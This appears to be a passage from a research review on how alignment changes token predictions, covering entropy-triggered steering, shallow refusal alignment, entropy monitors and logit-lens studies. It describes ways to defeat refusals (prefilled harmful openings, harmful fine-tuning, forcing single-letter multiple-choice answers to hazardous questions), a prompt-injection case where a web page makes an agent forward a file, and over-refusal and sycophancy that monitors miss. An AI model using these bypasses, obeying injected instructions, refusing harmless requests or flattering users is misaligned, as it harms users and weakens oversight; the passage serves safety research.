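To show that uncertainty finds the right positions, an experiment has to compare it with another trigger that selects the same number of positions. The main experiments on Nudging, BlendIn and gradient guidance don't include a random trigger, but *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does.

The method uses a value model trained to estimate, from a partial response, how good the finished response will be. At selected positions, it multiplies the base probability of each leading candidate token by e^(βV), where V is the value of the text with that token added and β sets the steering strength. The resulting distribution has the same form as the optimal distribution for a penalised reward. At other positions, the base model's distribution is unchanged.

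The researchers varied the share of steered tokens for each trigger and tested Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. Steering at high-entropy tokens gave the best results for nearly every share. Steering at random positions did worse in every setting. Steering only the first few tokens was competitive on harmful requests when the share was small, but raising the share soon stopped helping, and this method did poorly on ordinary instructions. Triggers based on how far back the model's attention reached gave inconsistent results.

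This experiment is the best evidence that entropy is a good trigger for steering, but the method gives entropy an advantage. Multiplying probabilities hardly changes a near-certain distribution unless the value model scores the alternatives very differently. Much of the steering under a random trigger therefore happens at positions where it leaves the token unchanged. A fairer comparison would match the triggers on the number of tokens that steering changed. The experiment shows where this kind of steering works, which may not be where alignment matters.

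The method is also less sparse than its title suggests, with the best results coming from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens. Steering more than that brought no further gain and sometimes lowered quality, which Hu and colleagues attribute partly to noise in the value model. An entropy threshold of about 1.0 worked well across models, and more positions exceeded it on harmful prompts than on other prompts. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens may strongly affect the text that follows.

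### Swapping tokens where the distributions diverge

The experiments in *Sparse but Critical* replace tokens where two models' predictions differ strongly. In forward cross-sampling, the base model generates text until the JS divergence between its distribution and the RLVR model's exceeds a threshold. The RLVR model then supplies one token, and the base model resumes. In reverse cross-sampling, the RLVR model generates the text and the base model supplies tokens at the high-divergence positions. Either procedure can also stop after a set number of replacements and let the main model finish alone.

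The table shows how many swaps Qwen2.5-32B needed to roughly match the other model's accuracy. The counts leave out swaps that produced the same token.

| Trained model and test | Forward: share of tokens (number) | Accuracy | Reverse: share of tokens (number) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 3.9% (38) | 8.2% → over 25% | 5.0% (29) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 7.8% (280) | 8.2% → over 44% | 10.1% (173) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
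| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 1.5% (13) | 5.3% → over 14% | 4.7% (31) | 12.7% → under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 6.5% (230) | 5% → over 33% | 9.9% (181) | 32% → under 4.5% |

Forward cross-sampling shows that a small share of the RLVR model's token choices is enough to produce its accuracy, although matching DAPO took more than 200 swaps per answer. Accuracy rose steadily as swaps accumulated, and even the first few had a measurable effect.

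The reverse results are harder to interpret. The tokens from the base model mostly looked plausible, and many seemed interchangeable with those they replaced, yet around 30 of them erased SimpleRL's gains. Meng and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's performance depends on a few critical decisions. Long chains of reasoning could also be so fragile that 30 slightly unnatural tokens from any source would make them fail. Inserting the RLVR model's own second choices at the same positions would help distinguish these explanations.

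Cross-sampling alone can't show whether the uncertain positions were the important ones. It selects positions by divergence, and many of DAPO's large divergences occur where the base model was confident.

### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

RL-Replace, from Zhang and colleagues, uses a simpler trigger with no threshold. When the base and trained models have different top tokens, it inserts the trained model's top token. Otherwise, it samples from the base model as usual. The main experiment used the Qwen3-4B base model and its GRPO-trained version on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts per problem.

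RL-Replace raised accuracy on AIME from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. It recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% interval 77% to 109%) while taking about 4% of its tokens from the trained model. On the easier MATH-500, it recovered between 86% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models. The 4% amounted to roughly 250 tokens per AIME response, because the average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, almost as long as the trained model's.

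Several controls break this result down.

| Condition | Accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, opening with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model, opening with "Alright, I" | 11.6% | 35.0% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top token at each disagreement | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| RL-Replace | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

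The trained model typically opens with "Alright, I have this problem", and every RL-Replace response started with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. This figure is uncertain because adding "I", which brings the opening closer to the trained model's, cut the recovery to 17%, and the base model's accuracy varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run.

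Another sensible first word might have brought much the same benefit as "Alright". In 43% of responses, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", where the base model was continuing the chat template instead of starting an answer.

The fourth condition tests whether it is enough to stop sampling where the two models disagree. The base model opens with "Alright" and then uses its own top token at those positions. This adds only 1.5 points to the opening's effect, while using the trained model's tokens there adds 5.2. The choice of token therefore matters more than turning off sampling.

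RL-Replace also helps show whether changes too small to alter the top token have any effect, which token counts left open. It discards all of these changes and loses less than one point of accuracy, but they do affect variety. Across 16 responses to a problem, the first 300 characters took an average of 3.2 distinct forms for the trained model, 9.7 for RL-Replace and 15.6 for the base model. With 256 attempts per problem, RL-Replace solved 67.5% of the problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, although its lead over the base model could be chance. In this model, then, where training left the top token unchanged, much of its effect was to narrow the range of answers.

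### What the borrowed tokens were

Zhang and colleagues classified the replacements in 38 successful responses to 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. The table leaves out replacements that changed only the tokenization.

| Kind of replacement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other content words, such as paraphrases | 6,794 | 74.7% |
| Mathematical typesetting | 1,074 | 11.8% |
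| First-person pronouns, added or removed | 434 | 4.8% |
| Numbers | 202 | 2.2% |
| Opening and pause words, such as "Alright" and "Wait" | 190 | 2.1% |
| Section headers | 185 | 2.0% |
| Punctuation | 177 | 1.9% |
| "Re", as in "Re-examining" | 43 | 0.5% |

Most of these replacements look like changes of wording, and many may have had no effect, because RL-Replace uses every flipped token, including near-ties, whether or not it helps. The mix of categories was almost the same on problems the trained model could solve by itself and on those it couldn't, so the counts don't indicate which kind of replacement helped.

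Single cases are more informative. One problem is to count the integer pairs that satisfy an equation whose solutions fall into two families. One RL-Replace response included a count of 51 pairs in one family and 67 in the other, for a total of 118. The base model's next token would have started a new section, but the trained model supplied "Wait", and a check for overlap followed. The families share one pair, so the correct answer is 117. The base model wrote most of that check, although it had never reached 117 in its own 16 attempts.

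The same word can also fail to correct a mistake. In a geometry problem, a borrowed "Wait" led to text questioning whether a rhombus's diagonals had to lie along the axes. They didn't have to, but the rest of the response still relied on that assumption and reached the wrong answer.

### Knowing where to intervene and what to write

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a fixed rule could insert the useful token "Wait" without consulting the trained model during generation. Forcing "Wait" whenever the base model started a section header straight after a formula cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. A similar rule for "Re" gave 4.3%, and the two rules together gave 2.3%. Making "Re" more likely without forcing it did not improve accuracy.

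Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens. Accuracy fell to 6.25%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. Some of these responses may already have been stuck, since the rule tended to keep inserting the word once it had started. The trained model uses the word about 5.7 times per response and does well, so the word's frequency doesn't explain the trained model's success.

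Accurately predicting where training will move the distribution is not enough either, since resampling at the predicted positions did not improve the base model's answers. Similarly, when Lin and Zhang kept the entropy trigger but let the model sample its own continuations instead of following the reward gradient, attack success rose from 26% to 38%. This was still below the original 54%, presumably because the reward model still chose the best segment. On the harder set of multiple-choice questions, dropping the gradient lowered the score by only about one point.

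Uncertainty thus helps with the easier half of the problem, deciding where to replace a token. The replacement itself has to come from a small aligned model, a reward model or the trained model, and the quality of that source affects how accurate the trigger needs to be. A false alarm wastes little more than computing time when the source is good, because the replacement will usually match the base model's token or be just as good, whereas each false alarm with a weak source may make the answer worse, as Gan and colleagues' failed pairings suggest.

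### The confident positions these experiments leave alone

Each word that Nudging inserts becomes part of the text the base model continues from, so it can change the model's predictions at hundreds of later positions, including ones where the model would have been confident. Suppose a base model would confidently write a wrong total after adding three numbers without writing out the steps. Inserting "step by step" earlier leads to different text, in which that prediction never comes up. Nudging has then corrected a confident error without replacing a confident token, so its success does not show that alignment only needs to change predictions where the base model is uncertain.

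Conversely, a position may look uncertain only because an earlier insertion put the base model in unfamiliar text. The share of tokens inserted during generation therefore does not measure how many predictions differed on the original text, and one early replacement can have a much larger effect than one near the end. RL-Replace borrowed 6.0% of tokens in the first tenth of its responses and between 3.1% and 3.8% in the second half.

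*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* calls every position above an entropy threshold a decision point, but such a threshold can miss important choices. *ARES* (2025), a study of reasoning in models that handle both images and text, points out that "but" and "however" can have very low entropy even when they mark a major turn in the argument. It found that averaging entropy over a short window of tokens identified critical moments better than single-token entropy did.

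Splitting RL-Replace's substitutions by the base model's entropy would test how much the replacements at confident positions matter. One run would use the trained model's token only at disagreements where the base model was uncertain, and another only where it was confident. A third would replace the same number of tokens, chosen at random from all disagreements. If the uncertain group recovered nearly all of the gain and the confident group almost none, uncertainty would be enough to find the changes that matter for mathematics. If a few confident replacements recovered a large share, an uncertainty trigger would be missing some of the most valuable changes. RL-Replace already runs both models at every step, so the experiment would need no new training.

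## Whether safety-critical changes in refusals fall on confident tokens

Researchers have studied refusals of harmful requests more closely, token by token, than any other safety behaviour. An aligned model is usually confident when it refuses, but that doesn't show whether the base model was confident at the same position. The evidence on the base model is indirect, and it doesn't settle whether training overturns a confident prediction at the start of a refusal. It does suggest that deeper safety training probably overturns some confident predictions later in the response.

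### Shallow safety alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call safety alignment "shallow" when it changes a base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens, just enough to start a refusal. They tested models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a tuned Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

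The researchers then gave the base models openings like these to continue. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the results harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The aligned versions scored 0% and 2.1% with no opening supplied, so five words made the base models about as safe as the aligned ones. The base models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so training can gain most of the safety benefit by changing only the opening.

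This test does not show that the base models were uncertain about how to begin, because the supplied opening replaces whatever the model would have written, whether the model assigned the refusal a probability of 30% or one in a million.

To test whether real aligned models rely on this shortcut, Qi and colleagues paired the same instructions with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo and computed KL(aligned ‖ base) at each position. For both Llama and Gemma, KL was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Low KL at later positions means that the aligned model predicts much the same continuation as the base model once a harmful answer is under way, but it does not measure how the models differ on the later tokens of an ordinary refusal.

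The height of the peak limits how confident the base model could have been in a different token. If the aligned model puts nearly all its probability on one refusal token, KL(aligned ‖ base) is close to −log q, where q is the base model's probability for that token. A KL of 2 nats means q is about 14%, so the base model could have been at most 86% sure of any other token. At 5 nats, q is about 0.7%, and the base model could have been 99% sure of a different opening or undecided among hundreds. A high peak is therefore compatible with training having overturned a confident prediction, but does not prove that this happened.

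Qi and colleagues give two reasons why training stays shallow. People who write example answers rarely begin a harmful answer and then refuse, so fine-tuning data contain few examples of this. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening, so it receives almost no penalty for what it would write next. Lyu and colleagues also prove that later tokens get little gradient when the base model already expects them.

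A shallowly aligned model can become unsafe if anything makes it start a response without refusing. Brief training on harmful examples can also undo its safety. Qi and colleagues found that the losses and gradients in this training were largest at the first few tokens, as we would expect when new data contradict the aligned model's confident predictions.

Their remedy is to train on responses that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal. This made the model differ more from the unaligned model at later tokens in harmful answers, and often made it more robust. They also designed a fine-tuning objective that limits how much the model's predictions for the opening tokens can change, to protect the safety training it already has.

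### How sure aligned models are when they refuse

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, measured the entropy of four aligned models' responses to 1,000 jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. They averaged entropy over all the tokens in each response.

| Aligned model | Mean entropy, safe responses | Mean entropy, harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
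| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 |

Entropy stayed low throughout safe refusals, starting from the first token. Words that named a risk had the lowest entropy on average, and words that signalled willingness to help had the highest. Shen and colleagues conclude that aligned models have an internal sense of when to refuse.

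A simpler explanation is that refusals are formulaic. Most use a few stock phrases, while a harmful answer is longer and can be worded in many ways. For the same reason, a helpful answer to a harmless request would probably also have higher entropy than a refusal. The two averages also come from different texts, so comparing them does not show how confident the model was in refusing at the point where it could have either refused or answered.

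In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful queries and examined how its refusals began. Every refusal began with "I", 96% with "I cannot fulfill" and the other 4% with "I apologize". They call these first few tokens safety trigger tokens.

Uniform openings suggest that a model is confident but don't establish it. If the model always takes its most likely token, it will write "I" every time, even if "I" has a probability of only 0.4. The probabilities vary more than the openings do. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of code generation, put the probability of a refusal opening between 0.52 and 0.92 across five aligned models. At the lower end, almost half the probability was on other openings.

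A confident first token does not necessarily mean a confident refusal, since "I" can begin both "I cannot" and "I can help". Whether the model refuses after "I" still depends on the request. Gu and colleagues use this in a defence that draws the first token of every response from the first tokens of the model's refusals. The defence made responses to jailbreaks much less harmful while leaving the model useful on ordinary requests.

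A model can also be uncertain about the next token when it is certain to refuse, because token entropy mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about the decision. When Gu and colleagues combined the same chat model with an existing defence that adds a safety reminder to the prompt, all its refusals to jailbreak prompts began with "I", but they split evenly between "I cannot fulfill" and "I apologize". If the model were equally divided on a single prompt, the entropy after "I" would be 0.69 nats, even though the model was certain to refuse.

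### What the base model may have predicted

No published study seems to report both the base model's entropy at the first refusal token and how much training changed the model's predictions there. In the closest study, *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful questions, ran the base Qwen2.5-7B on the same answers, and measured how much more probability the aligned model gave each token in the vocabulary. Averaged over all positions, "I" and "'m" gained the most, and the top ten also included "cannot", "provide", "or" and a comma.

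They then changed the base model's scores for the top 50 safety tokens while it answered harmful prompts. Adding 5 to the logit of each of these tokens at every step cut the share of successful attacks from 33.5% to 0.5%. The same boost for 50 random tokens resulted in a share of 35.0%. Preventing the model from choosing the 50 safety tokens raised the share to 41.5%.

The boost is strong, since adding 5 to a logit multiplies a token's odds by about 148 if no other logit changes. If the 50 tokens together held only 0.7% of the base model's probability, the boost would raise their share to about half. The base model could have given a harmful opening 99% probability and still have switched. Without any of these tokens, the base model still gave a safe response more than half the time, so it had other ways to avoid harm. This weakens Wang and colleagues' interpretation of the 41.5% as a sign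 that safety depends on these few tokens.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) offers some evidence that a base model's opening is less settled. Using 100 unsafe and 100 harmless prompts, the researchers searched for openings that were likely under the base Olmo-3-7B and tested how different openings affected which requests it refused. One opening built around "Okay", which they had first found as a cue for reasoning, made the base model's refusals more selective, closer to those of the tuned versions. Small changes at the start can thus change whether the base model refuses. But an opening can rank highly in such a search and still have a low probability on any given request.

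An average over many requests doesn't show how uncertain the model was on each one. In Qi and colleagues' test, Llama-2's base model avoided harm in about 31% of cases with no opening supplied. That rate could mean the model had a 31% chance of responding safely to every request, so the outcome was uncertain each time. It could also mean the model was almost certain to respond safely to 31% of requests and harmfully to the rest. In the second case, making the model safe would mean reversing a confident tendency on 69% of requests.

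### Safety changes beyond the opening

The argument that safety training can leave later predictions unchanged applies only to responses that open with a refusal. A model that stops partway through a harmful answer has to depart from the continuation the base model predicts. It might do so at an uncertain position, such as the start of a new sentence, without changing any confident prediction before that point.

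The training method affects how far into a response the changes extend. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) measured KL divergence from the original model on harmful requests. DPO and a related method that trains only on responses to avoid both changed mainly the first few tokens. Supervised fine-tuning with added examples of recovery from a harmful start produced larger changes, spread more evenly over later positions. The paper's own method, W-DOOR, moved the model furthest from the original and was also more robust when a response began harmfully.

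*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in 200 unsafe responses, compared with an unaligned model. Between positions 20 and 100, ordinary training lowered it by an average of 3.3 nats, equivalent to making a token about 27 times less likely, so its effect extended well past the opening. Training with a staged curriculum lowered it by an average of 9.0 nats, equivalent to making a token about 8,100 times less likely.

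An average reduction of 9.0 nats would be hard to reach by changing only uncertain positions. If the unaligned model was nearly certain of half of these tokens and training did not change those predictions, the other half would need an average reduction of 18 nats, a factor of about 66 million in probability. Extreme reductions at some tokens could produce this average, but it seems more likely that the curriculum also lowered the probability of tokens the unaligned model had confidently predicted. Breaking down the reductions by the unaligned model's entropy would show which explanation is right.

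In reasoning models, safety training can change the written reasoning as well as the answer. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to identify harmful intent in their written reasoning. They also rewarded the models for avoiding harmful content, keeping the reasoning and answer consistent, and giving useful advice. KL divergence from the model before safety training stayed high throughout the response on safety data but low on general data. On a benchmark that grades the reasoning as well as the answer, a 7B model's score for safe reasoning rose from 24.6% to 77.9%, while its share of safe responses rose from 71.8% to 98.9%.

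Qi and colleagues measured depth by whether a model still differs from the base model after a harmful start. Sustained KL on safety data does not necessarily show this kind of depth. A model that writes several sentences of safety analysis could differ from its earlier version throughout them and still fail to recover after starting a harmful answer. The two KL curves are comparable only if both come from the same kind of text.

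In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to use shallowness instead of removing it. Their model first writes a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision such as COMPLY or REFUSE, and then its reply. They train it with reinforcement learning, rewarding either the right decision or a reply that another model judges safe. Across five sets of multi-turn attacks, prompting Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to use this format raised its share of safe replies from 59.9% to 66.3%, and training it on the decision reward raised the share to 90.4%.

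Ma and colleagues report that the divergence caused by training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. They say it fades because the decision has already settled what follows. However, they measured KL divergence on text written by the original model, which was not instructed to write an assessment or decision. The marked decision position is where the decision falls in a model's own responses, so the curve cannot show what happens after a model has made a decision.

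Ma and colleagues provide better evidence that the decision matters by replacing the assessment and decision in 104 conversations and letting each model write the reply. Forcing REFUSE made even the untrained models safe every time. Forcing COMPLY made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained models stayed far safer than the untrained ones. Training therefore changed the replies as well as the choice of label, so some of the safety-critical changes came after the decision.

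Repeated sampling also showed that entropy can give a false alarm. When Qwen3-8B had a third label available, SAFE-REDIRECT, 20–30% of samples differed from its usual decision, but all of these swapped one safe label for another. An entropy score at the decision token would flag this as uncertainty, even though the model never complied.

### Position, token or entropy

Base models also tend to be uncertain at the start of a response, so either position or uncertainty could explain a peak in divergence there.

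*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines token position separately from token type. The researchers sampled 500 responses to harmful prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, which had already been through general post-training. They gave a second copy, the teacher, the same responses preceded by an instruction to refuse, and averaged the KL divergence between the two copies in both directions. This average peaked within the first 10 tokens and declined after about the thirtieth.

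For each common token, they calculated the average KL expected from its positions alone and subtracted this from its actual average. Suppose the average KL is 2.0 at position 1 and 0.2 at position 40, and "Sure" appears equally often at both. Its expected KL is 1.1, so if its actual average is 3.0, the excess is 1.9. In the real data, the excess was larger than the expected KL for the tokens with the highest KL, which included "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly" as well as formatting marks.

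Position explains only part of the divergence, but the method exaggerates the role of particular words. Fu and colleagues showed only the ten tokens with the highest average KL, which favours tokens with a large excess. The excesses must also balance out to zero over all tokens, so some will be positive. The word "Sure" marks a place where the response is about to comply. It doesn't cause the divergence, because both models compute their distributions before it appears.

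*EOPSA* (2026) found a similar mixture when it compared a student model with a safer teacher. Tokens in safety-critical categories were 29.0% of the high-KL candidates but accounted for 48.3% of their total KL, so on average each had about 2.3 times as much KL as the other candidates. Just over half of the total KL came from tokens that the study classes as stylistic noise.

The choice of text can also change the answer. *SafeSteer* (2026) looked for safety tokens by comparing a model with and without steering towards safety. On text written by the unsteered model, it selected mostly formatting tokens such as blank lines. The researchers attribute this to the unsteered model's inability to keep up a refusal at later positions, which made the comparison miss the tokens that mattered.

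None of these comparisons includes the base model's entropy. In the long mathematical answers that Zhang and colleagues studied, entropy predicted divergence very well, while relative position barely predicted it. That result may not carry over to refusals, where one early choice can determine the whole response.

### A measurement that would settle it

A direct test would give a base model and its aligned version the same harmful and harmless requests in the same format, and record the base model's full distribution over the first response token for each request. Base models sometimes continue the chat format instead of answering, so the test should use several prompt formats to distinguish uncertainty about the format from uncertainty about how to respond to the request.

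The test should also sample many complete responses to each request from the base model to estimate how often it refuses, because entropy reflects uncertainty about wording as well as about whether to refuse. If the base model refused most requests about half the time, training would have resolved that second uncertainty. If it nearly always complied with the requests that the aligned model refuses, training would have reversed a consistent tendency, even if the base model's first word was hard to predict.

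The second part would look at later turning points, where a more deeply aligned model breaks off a harmful answer. Researchers could mark the first token of each turn and measure the base model's entropy just before it. They would compare this with the entropy before other tokens at the same distance from the start, so that position could not explain any difference. They should also include positions where the aligned model does not break off, to see whether it continues at earlier points where the base model is confident.

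With both sets of measurements, researchers could predict KL from position alone, from base entropy alone and from the two together. If entropy improved the prediction among tokens at the same position, it would provide information beyond position. If KL stayed high for tokens with near-zero base entropy, an entropy threshold would miss those confident changes. A noise-altered copy of the base model would again control for mechanical effects.

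### Confident failures that an entropy monitor would miss

A monitor that flags uncertain tokens in a deployed model works only if the model tends to be uncertain when it fails. Shen and colleagues' data can be used to test this for harmful answers. They report the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, at any one threshold, between the shares of harmful and safe responses that fall below it. For Llama-3.2-3B, the gap was 0.303, so a threshold that caught 70% of its harmful responses would also flag at least 39.7% of the safe ones. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, 0.569, but a threshold that caught 90% of its harmful responses would still flag at least 33.1% of the safe ones.

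Shen and colleagues also used low entropy as a training reward, without safety labels. The rate at which Llama-3.1-8B resisted jailbreaks rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. This works when the model's most confident response is usually a refusal. The method compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces the more confident ones, so if all of them were harmful, it would still reinforce the most confident one.

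Further training can make a model assign high probability to the wrong decision. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, harmful fine-tuning cut the probability of a refusal opening to between 0.03 and 0.07, leaving at least 93% for other openings. If most of that went to one word, entropy would be low and an entropy monitor would not flag the change. Comparing the model with its earlier version would reveal it.

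Refusals can be confident mistakes. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a tuned model that refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon, with the same apology it uses for a question about blowing up a house. Kim and Kim trained base Llama-3.1-8B on refusals with an opening apology and an explanation, or with the explanation alone. The model trained with apologies fully answered only 39% of safe XSTest questions that sounded dangerous, compared with 71% for the model trained without them. The model trained without apologies still complied with only 2% of harmful requests on one benchmark, but on another it complied with 6%, up from 2% with apologies. An unwarranted apology may be as predictable as a warranted one, in which case entropy cannot distinguish them.

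False statements are a similar problem. In Liu's tests, entropy was only a weak guide to Qwen3-14B's errors on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. A model may assign high probability to a misconception that appeared often in its training data. A monitor would need to check the claim against another source.

A monitor that looks for uncertain tokens could also miss sycophantic answers, which agree with users instead of correcting them. If a user says that a wrong answer is right, that claim can make agreement more likely, and the model may be more certain than it would have been without it. To detect this, the monitor could rerun the question without the user's opinion and compare the two distributions.

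A harmful tool call, in which a model sends a command to other software, may contain few uncertain tokens. Much of a call is fixed syntax, and the rest is often copied from the context. Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to forward a file to an attacker's address. Once the model starts to follow the instruction, the address is easy to predict because it is already on the page. Entropy might be high earlier, when the model chose to make the call, but it could also be low then if the instruction was clear. Catching such a call requires checking whether the user authorised the action and where the file is going.

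## What the logit lens and other layer-by-layer measures show

Entropy and KL divergence can identify the tokens where a model is undecided or has changed, but they describe only its final predictions. A language model builds each prediction in a few dozen stages, called layers. A logit lens estimates the layer at which a prediction forms, while patching tests which layers can change the output. Researchers have applied both to aligned models but have rarely used a lens to compare an aligned model with its base.

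### How the lenses work

For each position, the model keeps an internal state of a few thousand numbers. Every layer computes a result from the state and adds it to the state. After the last layer, the model normalises the state (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the output matrix W_U, which has one row per token. This gives the logits, which the softmax converts into probabilities.

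The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes that final step early. If h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ, the lens computes

$$p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

A researcher runs the model on a text, saves the state at one position after every layer, applies this formula to each saved state and records how the token of interest ranks. The lens needs no training. At the last layer it reproduces the model's output exactly, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) checks this for every prompt.

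Earlier layers have no particular reason to store their results in the form that the output matrix expects. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the tokens that the logit lens ranks first in early layers mostly lie outside the thousand most common, probably just because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of those. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues describe in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), tries to correct the mismatch with a small translator for each layer, made up of a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ:

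$$q_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big)$$

The model stays fixed while training adjusts the translator to minimise KL(p_L ‖ q_ℓ), where p_L is the model's final distribution. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), a study of sycophancy, gives this objective.

Tuned-lens readings from early layers lean towards common words. The lens's translator could have learned to guess such words whatever the state contains, but *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tested for a bias from training and concluded that the readings reflect information in those layers.

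### What a lens can miss

*PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that the logit lens ranks first halfway through the model, and that information the model uses later may never appear as a top-ranked token.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* gives an example of overwriting. Its prompts told a 28-layer model not to use a particular word. In the high-pressure cases where the model complied, the forbidden word's probability rose until about layer 25, then fell to a final value of 0.22, compared with 0.93 without the instruction.

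*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) shows how much a lens can miss. Given sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," a small network trained on Gemma-2-2B's states found the next item 91% of the time at layer 5. The logit lens found it 0% of the time until layer 18. A tuned lens made such answers appear only two to five layers earlier, so simple translation between layers' formats could not remove most of the delay. However, the trained network may overstate how much information the early layers contain. At its best it was right 95% of the time, while the model's own top prediction was right only 78% of the time, so the network had partly learned to solve the task itself.

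A lens reading is therefore better evidence that information is present than that it is absent. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) makes a similar point about accuracy. If a lens decodes the right answer from a layer, a trained probe could too, but the lens may fail where a probe succeeds.

### When a refusal becomes the leading prediction

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, applied the logit lens to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. All 17 began with "I'm sorry, but I". "Sorry" ranked first in none of them at layer 18, in 14 at layer 22, and in all 17 by layer 23. The token that starts the refusal proper, such as "cannot" or the first piece of "can't", ranked first in 10 of the 17 at layer 22 and in 15 at the final layer.

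The last figure should be 17, because the model chose its most likely token at every step. "Cannot" and "can't" may have been so close in probability that a small numerical difference between the two runs swapped their order. If so, the uncertainty was about whether to use a contraction, and a refusal was very likely with either word.

Howard and colleagues warn that these readings do not identify the point where refusal is determined. In another experiment, they found that information that could influence a refusal was available more than 20 layers before "sorry" became the top-ranked token. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish ten categories of harm from the state at the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins. Its average AUROC was 0.937 at layer 22, but it was already 0.903 at layer 0. Every prompt in that test was harmful, so the classifier was identifying the kind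 of harm and not whether the model would refuse.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, used the tuned lens to study why models that refuse a hazardous question will answer the same question when it is multiple-choice. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For open questions, they tracked the first token of a typical refusal, usually "I". This token began 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other answers.

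| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: layers where the correct letter's probability jumps | 15–18 | 22–25 |
| Open question: layers where the refusal token's probability builds up | 11–25 | 16–35 |

When questions were multiple choice, the refusal token's probability stayed near zero at every layer, even for questions that the model usually refused in open form. The cause was the instruction to reply with a single letter, which cut the refusal token's probability in Llama from about 0.5 to 0.05 and raised the correct letter's to about 0.75 when added to the prompt. An entropy monitor would register a fairly confident answer to a question that the model would otherwise often refuse.

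The curves for the two formats are not fully comparable, because Epifantsev and colleagues trained a separate lens for each. A lens trained only on multiple-choice prompts can learn to predict a letter regardless of the hidden state, which would push early refusal readings towards zero. It could not learn which letter is correct that way, so the jump at layers 15–18 is better evidence than the early refusal readings.

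To test for a cause, they switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier positions. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65 and that of the refusal token rose from under 0.01 to 0.05, while switching off random heads in the same layers changed little. Refusal did not return in Qwen. Even in Llama, the letter remained far more likely than a refusal, so competition from these heads explains only part of the effect. The heads were also in roughly layers 24 to 31, well after the lens showed the answer forming. This may be partly because the selection favoured heads that write directly to the output, but the gap is still a good reason not to assume that the layer where a token becomes the most likely is the layer responsible for it.

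### Few lens comparisons of base and aligned models

Most lens studies follow a single model. Some include both a base model and a tuned one but don't compare their layers directly. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) tests whether wrong answers settle at later layers than right ones, using models that include Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version. They usually did, with 97% of the correlations positive, but 80% were below 0.3. The layer at which an answer settles is therefore a weak sign of uncertainty and can't replace measuring entropy at the output.

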